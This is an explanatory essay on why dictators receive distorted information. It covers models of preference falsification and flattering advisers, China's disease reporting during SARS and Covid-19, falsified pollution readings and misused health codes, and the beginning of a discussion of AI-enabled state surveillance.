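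The American government then sent its own team to look for the weapons. David Kay, who had led the search, told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". His successor reported that autumn that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Kay could still give interviews afterwards, whereas the Soviet head of statistics had been shot after reporting an accurate census. But voters re-elected Bush that November despite the error.

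### How soon governments correct their errors

The evidence suggests that open societies also make serious errors, as in Bihar, Malawi and Iraq, but tend to discover and correct them sooner than closed ones. The United States publicly abandoned its main claims about Iraqi weapons within two years. China took about two decades to lower its official figure for the 1958 harvest to the present one, and the Soviet Union kept the results of its 1937 census in archives for 53 years.

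These cases are not a fair sample, because undiscovered errors can't appear in the comparison. Democracies can also keep military secrets for a long time. The United States waited until 2005 to release an internal history concluding that a North Vietnamese attack reported in August 1964, and used to justify a wider war, never happened.

Even a quick correction can come too late. Bihar's government declared a famine late, but relief could still reach people who would otherwise have starved. Kay's admission about Iraq came ten months after the invasion, and by then thousands of Iraqi civilians had died.

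## Models of the dictator's information problem, 1989–2025

Since the late 1980s, economists and political scientists have used models to try to explain why a ruler who can punish anyone finds it so hard to get an honest answer. These models are simplified accounts of what each person knows and what they gain by saying it.

### Hidden discontent and the revolutions of 1989

On 21 December 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd that party officials had assembled. The crowd jeered, and film of the event shows his shock. Four days later a firing squad shot him and his wife. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues think he had no idea how unpopular he was (*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, 2024).

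The economist Timur Kuran had published a theory of such surprises earlier that year. He called the behaviour behind them preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view other than one's own because of social or political pressure. In his theory, people who dislike a government keep quiet until enough others have spoken up to make protest safe. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before he joins.

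Kuran illustrated this with a society of ten people whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person with a threshold of zero protests alone. That makes 10 per cent, which is too few to bring out anyone else, so the government looks secure. Then one of the people at 20 per cent has a bad encounter with an official, and his threshold drops to 10. He joins, which makes 20 per cent and brings out the other person at 20, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting and the government falls, although public opinion has barely changed.

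Neither the ruler nor his opponents can see the thresholds, so the theory explains why revolutions come as a surprise but does not predict when one will happen. The people who take part are surprised too. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier, and about three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

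### Yes-men and frightened subjects

Kuran's theory is about what the public hides, but subordinates also hide information from their superiors. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) models this in ordinary companies. In the model, a boss cannot check an employee's report against the facts, so he compares it with his own impression and rewards reports that match. Employees learn to guess what the boss thinks and to shade their reports towards it.

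A ruler who knows that officials shift their reports toward what they think he expects can correct for it, but only roughly. Suppose an official believes the harvest is 60 million tons, has heard that the ruler expects 100, and reports the midpoint, 80. The ruler can double the report and subtract his own expectation, which gives 60 again. But officials hear about the ruler's opinions second-hand. If this official had heard 110, he would have reported 85, and the same calculation would have given 70. If he had heard 90, it would have given 50. The ruler's estimates can therefore be right on average even if most of them are wrong.

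The boss in Prendergast's model could get honest reports by paying officials the same whatever they told him, but then they would gain nothing by working to find out the facts. He therefore has to accept some flattery to get some effort.

Filipp Golikov, the intelligence chief whose March 1941 report endorsed what Stalin already believed, fits this model closely. Mao fits it less well because he did not discount reports enough.

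Ronald Wintrobe, a Canadian economist, added fear to the problem in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). Frightened subjects hide what they think, so Wintrobe concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid. This original form of the dictator's dilemma concerns what he knows about his subjects' loyalty more than what he knows about harvests. Wintrobe's dictator responds by spending on both repression and rewards for his supporters. But rewarded supporters have the same reason to flatter him as frightened ones, since both depend on his favour.

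### Why a ruler might choose poor advisers

In Prendergast's model, the boss does not choose his employees, but a dictator can usually pick his ministers. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked whom he would pick. An able minister is better at noticing threats, such as a plot, a change in the public mood or a coming invasion. But he is also better at noticing when the ruler is about to lose, which is when a minister gains most by changing sides. In a later survey, *Authoritarian Institutions* (2024), Egorov and Sonin conclude that an insecure ruler will rationally choose loyal mediocrities and so create his own "informational bubble".

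They cite evidence from China that rulers do make this trade. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's purge of the party from 1966, the most competent members of the elite were the most likely to lose their posts. A study of 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army found that the leadership favoured political loyalty over combat experience when it worried more about domestic threats than foreign ones. The evidence on the party after Mao is mixed. One group of researchers found that it avoided the trap by moving officials between posts and promoting them within the party, but another found that personal connections mattered a great deal at the very top.

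In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes a paper in progress that extends the idea by letting the adviser also try to replace the ruler through a coup.

### How repression and bad decisions reinforce each other

The 2011 model doesn't explain why some rulers start with able advisers and end up with poor ones. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin 2026, first circulated in 2023) addresses this by letting the ruler decide each year whether to kill or imprison his opponents.

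The ruler is vulnerable in some years but can't tell which. He can take a costly precaution that always protects him, or go without it and fall if he turns out to be vulnerable. An adviser receives a signal about the danger, and his competence is the probability that the signal is right. The adviser may report it honestly or tell a ruler in danger that all is well. If the ruler survives, he finds out about the lie and the adviser loses his reward.

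The table shows an invented case in which the ruler is vulnerable in one year out of five. In this case, 40 per cent of competent advisers would betray him if they saw danger, and no mediocre ones would.

| | Competent adviser | Mediocre adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the signal is right | 95% | 60% |
| Chance that the danger is real when he sees it | 83% | 27% |
| Years in which the ruler takes the costly precaution | 14% | 44% |
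| Years in which the ruler falls | 8.6% | 8.0% |

The second row shows why loyalty differs. A mediocre adviser who thinks he sees danger is usually mistaken, so betraying the ruler is too risky for him even if he prefers the opposition. His poor advice leads to many needless precautions, but the ruler is slightly less likely to fall. A ruler might accept the extra risk to get better advice if he expects a quiet retirement, but not if he expects to be executed.

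A ruler who has killed his rivals is more likely to be executed if he is overthrown, because he would probably kill again if he returned to power. Fear of execution pushes him towards more loyal and less able advisers, whose bad advice makes his position worse. The early Soviet leadership shows how dangerous losing power can be. According to Egorov and Sonin's survey, 40 people joined the Politburo between 1919 and 1952, and only one of them left it during those years and survived.

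If the model is right, dictators should govern worse the longer they stay in power. Egorov and Sonin cite several studies that broadly support this, but acknowledge an exception in Spain, where Francisco Franco appointed able economic reformers in the late 1950s, two decades into his rule. They note that he had sharply reduced repression beforehand. Regular changes of leader could also interrupt the decline. Egorov told Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023) that China had in effect restarted the process by replacing its leaders about once a decade, but that it might now follow the usual pattern because Xi Jinping had removed the limit on presidential terms.

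### The invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 expecting a very short war. In a 2022 report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that the plan allowed ten days for the invasion itself. On 26 February the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published an article celebrating victory and quickly withdrew it. Russian troops failed to take Kyiv, the capital, and had retreated from the area around it by early April.

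Egorov and Sonin trace the mistake to the people around Vladimir Putin. Over his quarter-century in power, he relied more and more on old personal connections and gave high office to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before the invasion, they write, he ignored military and foreign-policy experts who said publicly or privately that they didn't support the war.

At least one accurate warning was published. On 3 February Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel who had served on the Russian General Staff, wrote in a Moscow military weekly that Ukrainians would not welcome the Russian army and that nobody should expect a quick victory. Serving officials were more careful. At a televised meeting on 21 February Putin asked his senior officials, one by one, whether to recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated,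 Putin told him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin stammered before giving the expected answer.

Putin's error therefore looks partly like a refusal to believe. Ignorance probably contributed too, because the war showed that his army was badly prepared and short of supplies, and it isn't known how much of this his generals had told him.

Fear and flattery can't fully explain the mistake, however. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. He had no reason to please Putin, yet he also overestimated the Russian army. Many outside analysts underestimated Putin's willingness to go to war, and took the troops on the border for a bluff because a war would do so much damage to both sides.

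The model also fits the invasion of Ukraine only loosely. Its advisers misjudge or conceal a domestic threat to the ruler's position, while the most damaging misjudgement in 2022 concerned another country's army and people. Egorov and Sonin present the paper as a theory of regimes prone to large mistakes, not of war, and they don't claim that anyone betrayed Putin. It is also too early to say that the invasion was a mistake from his own point of view. A column on the economics site VoxEU warned that it might still help him keep power, the one thing he cares about.

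### Putkaradze's equations

In Egorov and Sonin's model the quality of advice falls as advisers change. Putkaradze, a mathematician at the University of Alberta, keeps the same advisers and asks how their lies grow over the years. His ruler has a target, such as a grain harvest, and steers towards it using their reports:

d*v* = *α*(−*v* + *e*) d*t* + *σ* d*W*

d*e* = −*k* *g*(*e*, *v*) d*t*

The quantity *v* is true output minus the target, so a shortfall is negative. The advisers' lie, *e*, is also negative when it hides a shortfall. The ruler sees only *v* − *e* and pushes output up or down in proportion to that gap. The constant *α* sets how fast his orders take effect. Putkaradze assumes a delay of about two months, which makes *α* 0.5 per month. Each d*t* is a short time interval, and *σ* d*W* adds random shocks, such as bad weather, whose usual size is *σ*.

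In the second equation, *g* is never negative, so the minus sign means that the lie can only grow. It grows faster when the true shortfall is large, but slows down once the lie itself is large because advisers have to stay believable. The constant *k* sets the overall speed. Putkaradze chose 0.05 per month for every dictatorship, based on a rough guess about democracies. Democracies usually change their leaders after eight to ten years, so he supposed that errors would grow about a hundredfold in eight years.

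The following table shows the ruler's response when the target is 100 and true output is 90.

| Reported output | *e* | Gap the ruler sees (*v* − *e*) | Correction he orders, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | −10 | +5 |
| 96 | −6 | −4 | +2 |
| 100 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | −11 | +1 | −0.5 |

Once reported output reaches 100, the ruler sees no gap and stops correcting, although true output is still 10 short. With the settings of Putkaradze's first simulations and no random shocks, the lie then grows by about half a unit a year. The ruler sees output slightly above target and eases off, so true output falls at the same pace. After ten years it would be between 84 and 85, and he would still believe he was meeting his target.

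Putkaradze assumes that a new ruler's advisers start out honest, so the ruler does well at first. In the simulations the shortfall shrinks to about a tenth of its original size in the first year, then grows again, and after twelve and a half years it is several times larger than at the start. Stricter control, in which orders take effect ten times faster, only halves the eventual shortfall. Listening to ten advisers instead of one doesn't help, because all ten lie in the same direction and their average lie grows along with the shortfall.

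Putkaradze tested the model on Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. He treated the official harvest figure as the target and the difference between it and Western estimates as the shortfall. To fit the model to the data, he kept his assumed values of *α* and *k* and adjusted the starting point, the size of the lie at which advisers become cautious, and the amount of random variation. The fitted curve follows the general trend, with advisers becoming cautious when the lie reaches about 1.6 million tons, or 2.5 per cent of the harvest.

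The fitted curve is weak evidence for the model. The official harvest figure was itself the lie, and it also depended on changes in how officials measured the crop, so it is a poor substitute for the target. The theory is about what Stalin believed, but the data contain no separate record of that. Many other curves would also fit a dozen or so yearly figures with a rough trend. The fitted curve also begins with a shortfall of 9.7 million tons and a lie of the same size in 1924, when Stalin had only just risen to power, which contradicts the assumption that a new ruler's advisers are honest.

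The assumption that advisers never scale back their lies is also doubtful. Putkaradze argues that an adviser who suddenly told the truth would make things look worse and would have to explain why. But Soviet officials regularly lowered their harvest estimates after collecting the grain, and in August 1959 the Chinese government cut its figure for the 1958 harvest by a third. A newly appointed official can also correct the figures safely by blaming his predecessor.

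Putkaradze tried a version in which advisers can reduce the lie without the ruler noticing while the true shortfall is small. Some simulated regimes then stayed near their targets for forty years, but others still broke down, often after several shocks in quick succession. The main model's continual decline therefore depends heavily on the assumption that advisers can't reduce the lie in this way, which the Soviet and Chinese records contradict.

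### When the dilemma does not arise

Gehlbach and colleagues question Wintrobe's conclusion that a more repressive dictator must be less secure. Repression hides discontent, but it also gives the ruler police and soldiers who can stop a revolt, so its overall effect on the ruler's security depends on which matters more.

Their ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. A popular ruler always hears cheers. An unpopular one hears them with a probability *q* that rises with repression. If *p* is the chance that the ruler is popular before anyone has heard the crowd, then

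chance that a cheered ruler is popular = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

The ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which is expensive but always saves him. The opposition then decides whether to rebel, and wins only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised. In the invented example below, *p* is 40 per cent, and the opposition rebels if it puts the chance that he is unpopular above 40 per cent.

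| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler hears cheers | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Cost of mobilising, as a share of the value of power | What happens after cheers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 77% | 90% | He does not mobilise and nobody rebels |
| Moderate | 60% | 53% | 60% | He does not mobilise and the opposition rebels |
| Severe | 95% | 41% | 10% | He mobilises and nobody rebels |

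Under mild repression the cheers are mostly sincere and the opposition knows it, so the ruler faces no dilemma. He also faces none when the crowd jeers, because he then knows he has to mobilise. Under moderate repression he gambles that the cheers are real, while the opposition gambles that they are not. Ceaușescu lost a gamble of this kind. Under severe repression nobody believes the cheers, but mobilising takes little effort, so the ruler does it every time. He still doesn't know whether he needed to, but his ignorance leads to unnecessary mobilisations instead of a loss of power.

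The ruler's difficulty comes partly from his opponents' beliefs, since even a popular ruler is in trouble if nobody believes he is popular. Elections can help him if they are only partly rigged, because a victory would persuade nobody if he were certain to win. In the example with moderate repression, his best plan is an election that he always wins if he is popular and wins about 74 per cent of the time if he is not. A victory then raises the opposition's estimate of the chance that he is popular from 53 to 60 per cent, just enough to keep them at home. His chance of surviving rises from 53 to 88 per cent.

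Rulers risk losing such elections. Augusto Pinochet of Chile lost a plebiscite in 1988 and eventually had to step down. Elections can also lead to more repression. A ruler who has no other way to prove his popularity may limit repression so that people believe his public support is sincere. If an election can prove it instead, he has less reason to hold back. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), the published version of the paper, presents this as a paradox. Where a ruler can easily build a police state, elections can instead persuade him to use less repression.

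Several of the model's assumptions favor the ruler. His security forces never fail or change sides, and he can commit in advance to an amount of fraud. The model covers only his popularity. A ruler who knew exactly how many people hated him could still be wrong about how much grain they had, so the model doesn't contradict what Prendergast or Fan and colleagues say about false reports.

### How rulers try to get honest reports

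Real rulers know that people lie to them, and most have tried to do something about it. Egorov and Sonin point out that a free press informs the ruler but may also show his subjects how many others share their anger. They add that if he uses a secret service to keep the information to himself, he depends on its officers and has to share power and money with them.

Communist governments often produced two versions of the news. In 1921, Lenin asked for truthful information in an unofficial form for the leaders of the international Communist movement and an official form for everybody else. In China, journalists at the state news agency Xinhua have long written secret bulletins for senior officials alongside their published stories. The author of a secret report can disclose a failure without embarrassing the party in public, but may still fear the report's readers.

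Rulers also ignore secret reports. East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff in 1989 and even more informers. It told the leadership about growing discontent, but Erich Honecker, the party leader, said after his fall that he had never paid the reports much attention because he could have learned the same things from the Western media.

Some rulers set several agencies to watch the same thing, so that each can expose the others' mistakes. Stalin had separate military and civilian intelligence services in 1941, and both sent him warnings of the German attack. The method works best when an agency gains by being right. If the ruler has made his own opinion known and judges every agency by it, as Stalin did, the agencies all have the same reason to slant their reports toward his opinion, and he may mistake their agreement for proof that he is right.

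Petitions come from people who want something fixed, so they can contain details that officials would leave out. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov, who studied complaints in Communist Bulgaria, argues that the number of complaints also measured trust in the government, because people complain only if they expect a response. A fall in complaints can therefore mean that people have lost that trust.

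China's petition system lets people take grievances against local officials to Beijing. For years, the central government ranked local governments partly by how many petitioners came from their areas, which gave officials a reason to stop people from making the journey. Some sent men to intercept petitioners and lock them up in illegal "black jails". Officials had responded to grain targets in much the same way, by controlling the number. Beijing dropped the ranking in 2013.

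Elections can supply some of the same information if the ruler gives people enough freedom to show displeasure. Egorov and Sonin cite research suggesting that Beijing learned about peasants' concerns from village elections, and that authoritarian governments elsewhere spent more on education and welfare after poor election results. But a village election can reveal only problems that villagers know about and dare to raise.

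A ruler can also let newspapers criticise local officials while shielding himself from criticism. Egorov, Sonin and Sergei Guriev found that dictatorships with more oil had less media freedom, but found no such relationship in democracies. They argue that a ruler without oil revenue needs a working economy, and therefore needs to know which bureaucrats are failing, while a ruler with plenty of oil can do without that information.

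The limits of this tolerance are usually unwritten. In April 2003 the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a newspaper in Guangzhou, reported that a young migrant, Sun Zhigang, had died after being beaten in police-run detention, where he was held because he lacked a residence permit. The story caused national anger, and within two months the central government had abolished the detention system. The next year a Guangzhou court sentenced two of the newspaper's managers to more than ten years in prison for corruption. Many Chinese journalists took the case to be revenge by local officials.

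## Automatic reporting in China, 2003–2022

The *Southern Metropolis Daily* had also angered officials in December 2003 by reporting a new case of SARS before the government announced it. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, appeared in southern China in late 2002 and killed nearly 800 people worldwide. Chinese officials hid how far it had spread for months. After the outbreak, the government built an online system through which hospitals could report dangerous diseases directly to Beijing. This system is a closer test than any earlier case of whether technology can fix failures in official reporting.

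### SARS and the system built after it

In early April 2003 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said that Beijing had 12 cases of SARS. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, wrote to two television stations that one military hospital alone had about 60. Neither station broadcast his letter, but it reached the foreign press. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's official total from 37 cases to 339.

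The rules had made concealment easy. According to *Beyond pilotitis*, a study of digital health projects, provinces needed the health ministry's permission to announce an epidemic. The law also didn't require local governments to report atypical pneumonia, the diagnosis doctors gave SARS patients. Even routine figures moved slowly. *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014* recounts that counties once mailed their monthly totals through city and provincial offices, which took 30 to 40 days. Computers later sped this up, but until the end of 2003 the data still passed through every level.

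The online system opened in 2004 and cost 730 million yuan, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. Ten years later it covered 98 per cent of health facilities at county level and above. A doctor who diagnosed a listed disease had to report it within 24 hours, and a team at the national Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Beijing watched the reports day and night. China now had a reporting system for infectious diseases close to the one Viktor Glushkov had wanted for Soviet factories.

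The designers had also allowed for new diseases. A doctor could enter a case as "pneumonia of unknown etiology", or unknown cause, if the patient did not respond to the usual treatment. But local officials still had a role. *Epidemiology of Imported Infectious Diseases, China, 2005–2016* notes that disease-control centres at the various levels checked the data, and hospitals also answered to local health authorities and the party.

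The system worked well in several outbreaks. According to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, officials in 2013 had to report cases of a dangerous bird flu within two hours of confirming them. In November 2019 the CDC warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an online exercise about a traveller arriving with an infectious disease. Gao Fu, the head of the national CDC, said in a speech that year that there would "never be another Sars incident".

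### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

Doctors in Wuhan did report early cases of Covid-19, but to local offices. The table draws mainly on Oxford University Press's *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024), adapted from a book by the political scientist Dali Yang.

| Date | In Wuhan | In Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December | Several hospitals report unexplained pneumonia to local disease-control centres | |
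| 29 December | One hospital reports seven cases to the city and provincial health commissions | |
| 30 December | The city health commission tells hospitals to submit their cases and keep them secret | Gao learns of the outbreak online and sends a team |
| 31 December | The city announces 27 cases | |
| 1 January | Police announce the punishment of eight "rumormongers" | A national health official tells a Wuhan laboratory not to release its results |
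| 3 January | Some of the first cases enter the national system | |
| 9 January | A hospital enters two more cases, which then disappear from the system | The government announces that a new coronavirus caused the outbreak |
| 11 January | The city reports 41 confirmed cases and says it has found no new infections since 3 January | |
| 14 January | | Health officials hold a confidential national teleconference |
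| 20 January | | The physician Zhong Nanshan says on television that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | The authorities seal off the city | |

Gao learned of the outbreak from two leaked internal notices. "Everyone saw it on the internet," he told a reporter, according to The Japan Times (2020). He then phoned the head of Wuhan's disease-control centre and learned that the city had far more cases than the number that should have triggered a report.

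Any Wuhan hospital could have entered its cases without asking anyone, but hospitals had come to consult local health officials first, apparently to avoid embarrassing local leaders. In January officials began to require this. On 3 January a district official told a doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital that the illness was a "special contagious disease" and should be reported only after superiors had given notice. Cases then needed confirmation from city and provincial authorities.

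The city also restricted what counted as a case. From 3 January, patients were counted only if they had visited a particular seafood market or been in close contact with a patient who had. On the same day, doctors at another hospital identified an infected family of three who had never been there. Leaving out such patients removed much of the evidence that the virus was spreading from person to person. The market also continued to look like the source of all the infections, because every confirmed case now had a link to it.

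Officials disagree about who failed to report. Hubei province and Wuhan claimed to have informed the national CDC promptly, and the province gave an award to Zhang Jixian, the doctor whose hospital had reported the seven cases. The CDC's deputy director, Feng Zijian, said the direct system was "not activated that expeditiously". Good Authority's *China’s early warning system didn’t work on covid-19. Here’s the story* (2020) notes that an award for a report on 29 December implies that earlier cases had gone unreported. But several hospitals had reported cases two days earlier, so the local offices that received those reports bear much of the blame.

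Some of the published dates also conflict. *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China* says that Wuhan's disease-control centre reported its first case on 8 December. Oxford University Press's chronology gives that as the date the first recorded patient fell ill, which investigators worked out later. The chronology is more plausible, because there is no other sign of an official report so early. *Insights from the comparisons of SARS-CoV and COVID-19 outbreaks* says that the disease entered the online system only on 20 January. The government made it a notifiable disease in its own right that day, so the cases entered on 3 January were probably recorded as unexplained pneumonia.

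The failure of the online system explains only part of the delay. Beijing learned of the outbreak three days after the hospitals' reports of 27 December, about two weeks after doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital first saw a case they could not explain. It took another three weeks to tell the public that the virus spread between people. According to one model cited in the newspaper investigation, acting three weeks earlier might have prevented 95 per cent of China's cases. Such models assume that an earlier response would have been just as strict, which is doubtful because officials then knew of only a few dozen patients.

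Wuhan's misleading figures contributed to those three weeks, but Beijing had other information. By the start of January several laboratories had sequenced the virus, and on 13 January Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan. Dali Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, argues that experts and officials had the data but gave too much weight to the market and too little to human transmission. Swaine (2020) faults both the local authorities and the first expert teams from Beijing. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the public silence from 14 January, because national officials were by then confidentially telling the provinces to prepare.

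The government has since tried to make the system less dependent on local permission. A revised law, in force since September 2025, bans interference with reporting and allows strict measures before anyone has identified the disease. New rules require hospitals to monitor visits to fever clinics, and officials to watch online sales of medicines. In February 2026 the government announced rewards for the first people to report a major outbreak. Dali Yang expects China to respond better next time, but he thinks passing on bad news could still damage a local official's career.

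### Automatic pollution monitors

Air pollution is easier to report than a new disease because nobody has to make a diagnosis. In the 2000s Chinese cities already had instruments that measured PM10, particles of dust and soot up to 10 micrometres across. But local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to Beijing without outside checks, so they could leave out bad days or enter lower numbers. Until the rules changed, a city needed only 60 days of readings to calculate a yearly average.

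In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings of fine particles. These usually showed worse air than the official figures did, and public distrust grew. The central government was also starting to judge local officials partly on air quality, so it needed figures it could trust. It ordered cities to connect their monitors to a network that sent readings to Beijing in real time and published them every hour. Software compared readings from nearby stations and flagged inconsistencies.

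Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the change to measure how much cities had been hiding. They collected daily readings from 654 stations in 123 cities between 2011 and 2016, along with the date on which each city automated. In simplified form, they estimated

reported PM10 = *β* × automated + trend before + trend after + controls,

where "automated" is 0 until the change and 1 afterwards. Real pollution changes from day to day, but it has no reason to jump on the date when a city connects its monitors. A jump, measured by *β*, therefore suggests that the earlier figures were too low. The instruments for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so new equipment can't explain it.

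Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump at the same time, so worse air probably doesn't explain the rise, even though many cities automated on 1 January, in the middle of the smoggy season. Cities that automated at the start of 2013 also kept reporting higher pollution for the rest of the year, compared with cities that had not yet automated.

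The pattern fits the incentives of local officials. PM10 determined a city's pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time, so officials had the most reason to falsify it. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and sulphur dioxide showed no significant change.

Greenstone and colleagues estimated the true levels before automation by training a neural network on later readings, satellite data and weather. Their estimate was about 108 micrograms per cubic metre, 29 per cent above the 84 that the cities had reported. This is probably a better guide to the earlier years than the jump itself, although it assumes that the relationship between haze and ground-level dust stayed the same.

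Only some cities cheated. Of the 74 cities with good enough data to test separately, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and 12 had estimated jumps of more than 75 micrograms. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air were more likely to under-report, so the central government had the least accurate information about many of the most polluted places. Residents had been misinformed too, and online searches for face masks tripled after automation, though the government was also publicising the dangers of smog at the time.

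### Tampering with the monitors

Automation prevented officials from entering a lower number, but they could still alter the air that reached the sensor. Some sprayed water near the monitors to bring down the dust. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings looked suspiciously low. In Linfen, in Shanxi province, tampering lowered the readings by 30 to 50 per cent. Police detained 16 people, and a court sentenced the former head of the environmental bureau to two years in prison.

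Some cities reduced pollution only near the monitors. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that pollution near automated monitors fell 3.2 per cent relative to areas farther away. According to HKUST (2025), the researchers also identified 121 documents from 72 cities that mentioned measures such as traffic restrictions near the monitors. People living close to a monitor breathed cleaner air, but the readings no longer represented the city as a whole.

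In 2016 the central government took about 1,500 pollution monitoring stations away from city governments and hired six private companies to run them. It paid the companies directly so that they would not depend on the cities. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, report that cities responded by giving other contracts to whichever company ran their monitors. The chance that a city's company had such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5 per cent. After a contract, reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. They estimate that collusion cancelled 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's improvement in the cities that gave such contracts.

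The increase in contracts appeared only in cities whose leaders were young enough for promotion, which supports the idea that careers were the motive. But the evidence for tampering is indirect. Lin Yang (2026), who discussed the paper at a conference, noted that the satellite data cover squares 10 kilometres wide. If a city moved polluters a few kilometres away from a monitor, the reading would fall without any tampering, and the satellite might not detect the move. A city might also hire the company because it was already working there. She added that the reform at least made manipulation more expensive, because cities had to pay for it through contracts.

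Local governments in democracies may also avoid unwelcome readings. *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* found that a monitor in Jersey City, in the United States, took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with pollution alerts.

### Health codes and the Henan banks

In 2020 Chinese cities began using smartphone apps to control the movement of people who might have Covid-19. Each user had a health code, usually green, yellow or red, based on data such as test results and recent travel. People had to show a green code to enter many buildings or use public transport, and a red one could mean quarantine. The codes inevitably stopped some healthy people and missed some infected ones, and local officials could also change them for reasons unrelated to health.

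In the spring of 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. When depositors tried to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest, many found that their health codes had turned red. The party's disciplinary commission in Zhengzhou later reported that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, including 871 who were outside the city and had scanned a copy of a Zhengzhou entry code that someone had sent them. The authorities punished five officials. Despite the red codes, hundreds of depositors protested in Zhengzhou that July.

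In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that such episodes damaged trust because people saw that officials could change a health code for political convenience. The false codes also corrupted the health data. Anyone who used red codes to judge infection risk in Henan would have counted more than a thousand bank customers as possible carriers.

Pollution monitors and health codes both produced results automatically, but a monitor measured dust, while a health code could record an official's decision. To falsify a monitor's reading, someone had to interfere with the equipment or the air around it, and readings from a satellite or a neighbouring station could reveal the fraud. An official with access to the health codes could change one from a computer. The disease-reporting system was between the two, because a virus is physical but doctors had to decide what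 to enter and local officials could tell them to wait. Automation therefore protects information better when a sensor measures it directly than when officials can enter, approve or override the data.

### The end of zero-Covid

Zero-Covid was China's policy of stopping every outbreak through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. By late 2022 the virus spread much more easily than the original strain, and the controls were seriously damaging the economy. In November a fire killed ten people in an apartment building in Ürümqi, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Protests spread to several cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its restrictions.

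Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the sudden change partly to anger that had built up under a rigid system of digital control. This is plausible, but the new variant might have defeated the policy even if every health code had been accurate. Beijing could also have known about the discontent and hoped to outlast it, so the protests don't show that it was unaware.

After the policy ended, the government had less need for accurate figures. It ended mass testing, and on 25 December the National Health Commission stopped publishing daily case counts. Officials had also narrowed the definition of a Covid death to death from respiratory failure caused by the virus. In January 2023, after criticism from the World Health Organization, the government used a broader definition and reported 59,938 hospital deaths since 8 December.

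Although China had one of the world's largest disease-reporting systems, researchers had to estimate the death toll from other sources. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) used obituaries from three universities and the frequency of online searches for terms such as "crematorium" to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths in December and January among people aged 30 and over. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.71 to 4.43 million, because university staff are not typical of the population. But even the lowest figure is almost twelve times the official count, which left out people who died at home.

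## AI as a way of watching the population and local officials, 2022–2026

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted that artificial intelligence would favour dictators. Twentieth-century dictatorships tried to gather all information in one place and could not cope with it. Harari thought machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in examples and uses them to make predictions, would turn this weakness into a "decisive advantage". The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes and disputes this prediction in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023).

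### How AI might end the ruler's ignorance

The argument for Harari's view is that a ruler with enough sensors no longer has to rely on officials. Steven Feldstein, another political scientist, made an early version of this argument when he wrote that AI helps autocrats with "principal-agent loyalty problems", the difficulty of making subordinates serve the ruler instead of themselves, and that it costs much less than older kinds of surveillance.

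China has gone furthest in building such a system. According to *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025), the country has 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people. Weber expects local officials to lose the ability to play down riots or exaggerate successes, because the information would come from cameras and computers rather than from people seeking promotion. The region around Beijing, with 109 million people, was the first to share data across provincial borders, and the region around Shanghai, with 174 million, has followed. The two regions hold about a fifth of China's population.

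The system still has gaps. Cities bought equipment from different companies, so their systems cannot always exchange data. Soviet ministries had the same problem with their computers in the 1970s. Information from Tibet still reaches Beijing through several layers of officials.

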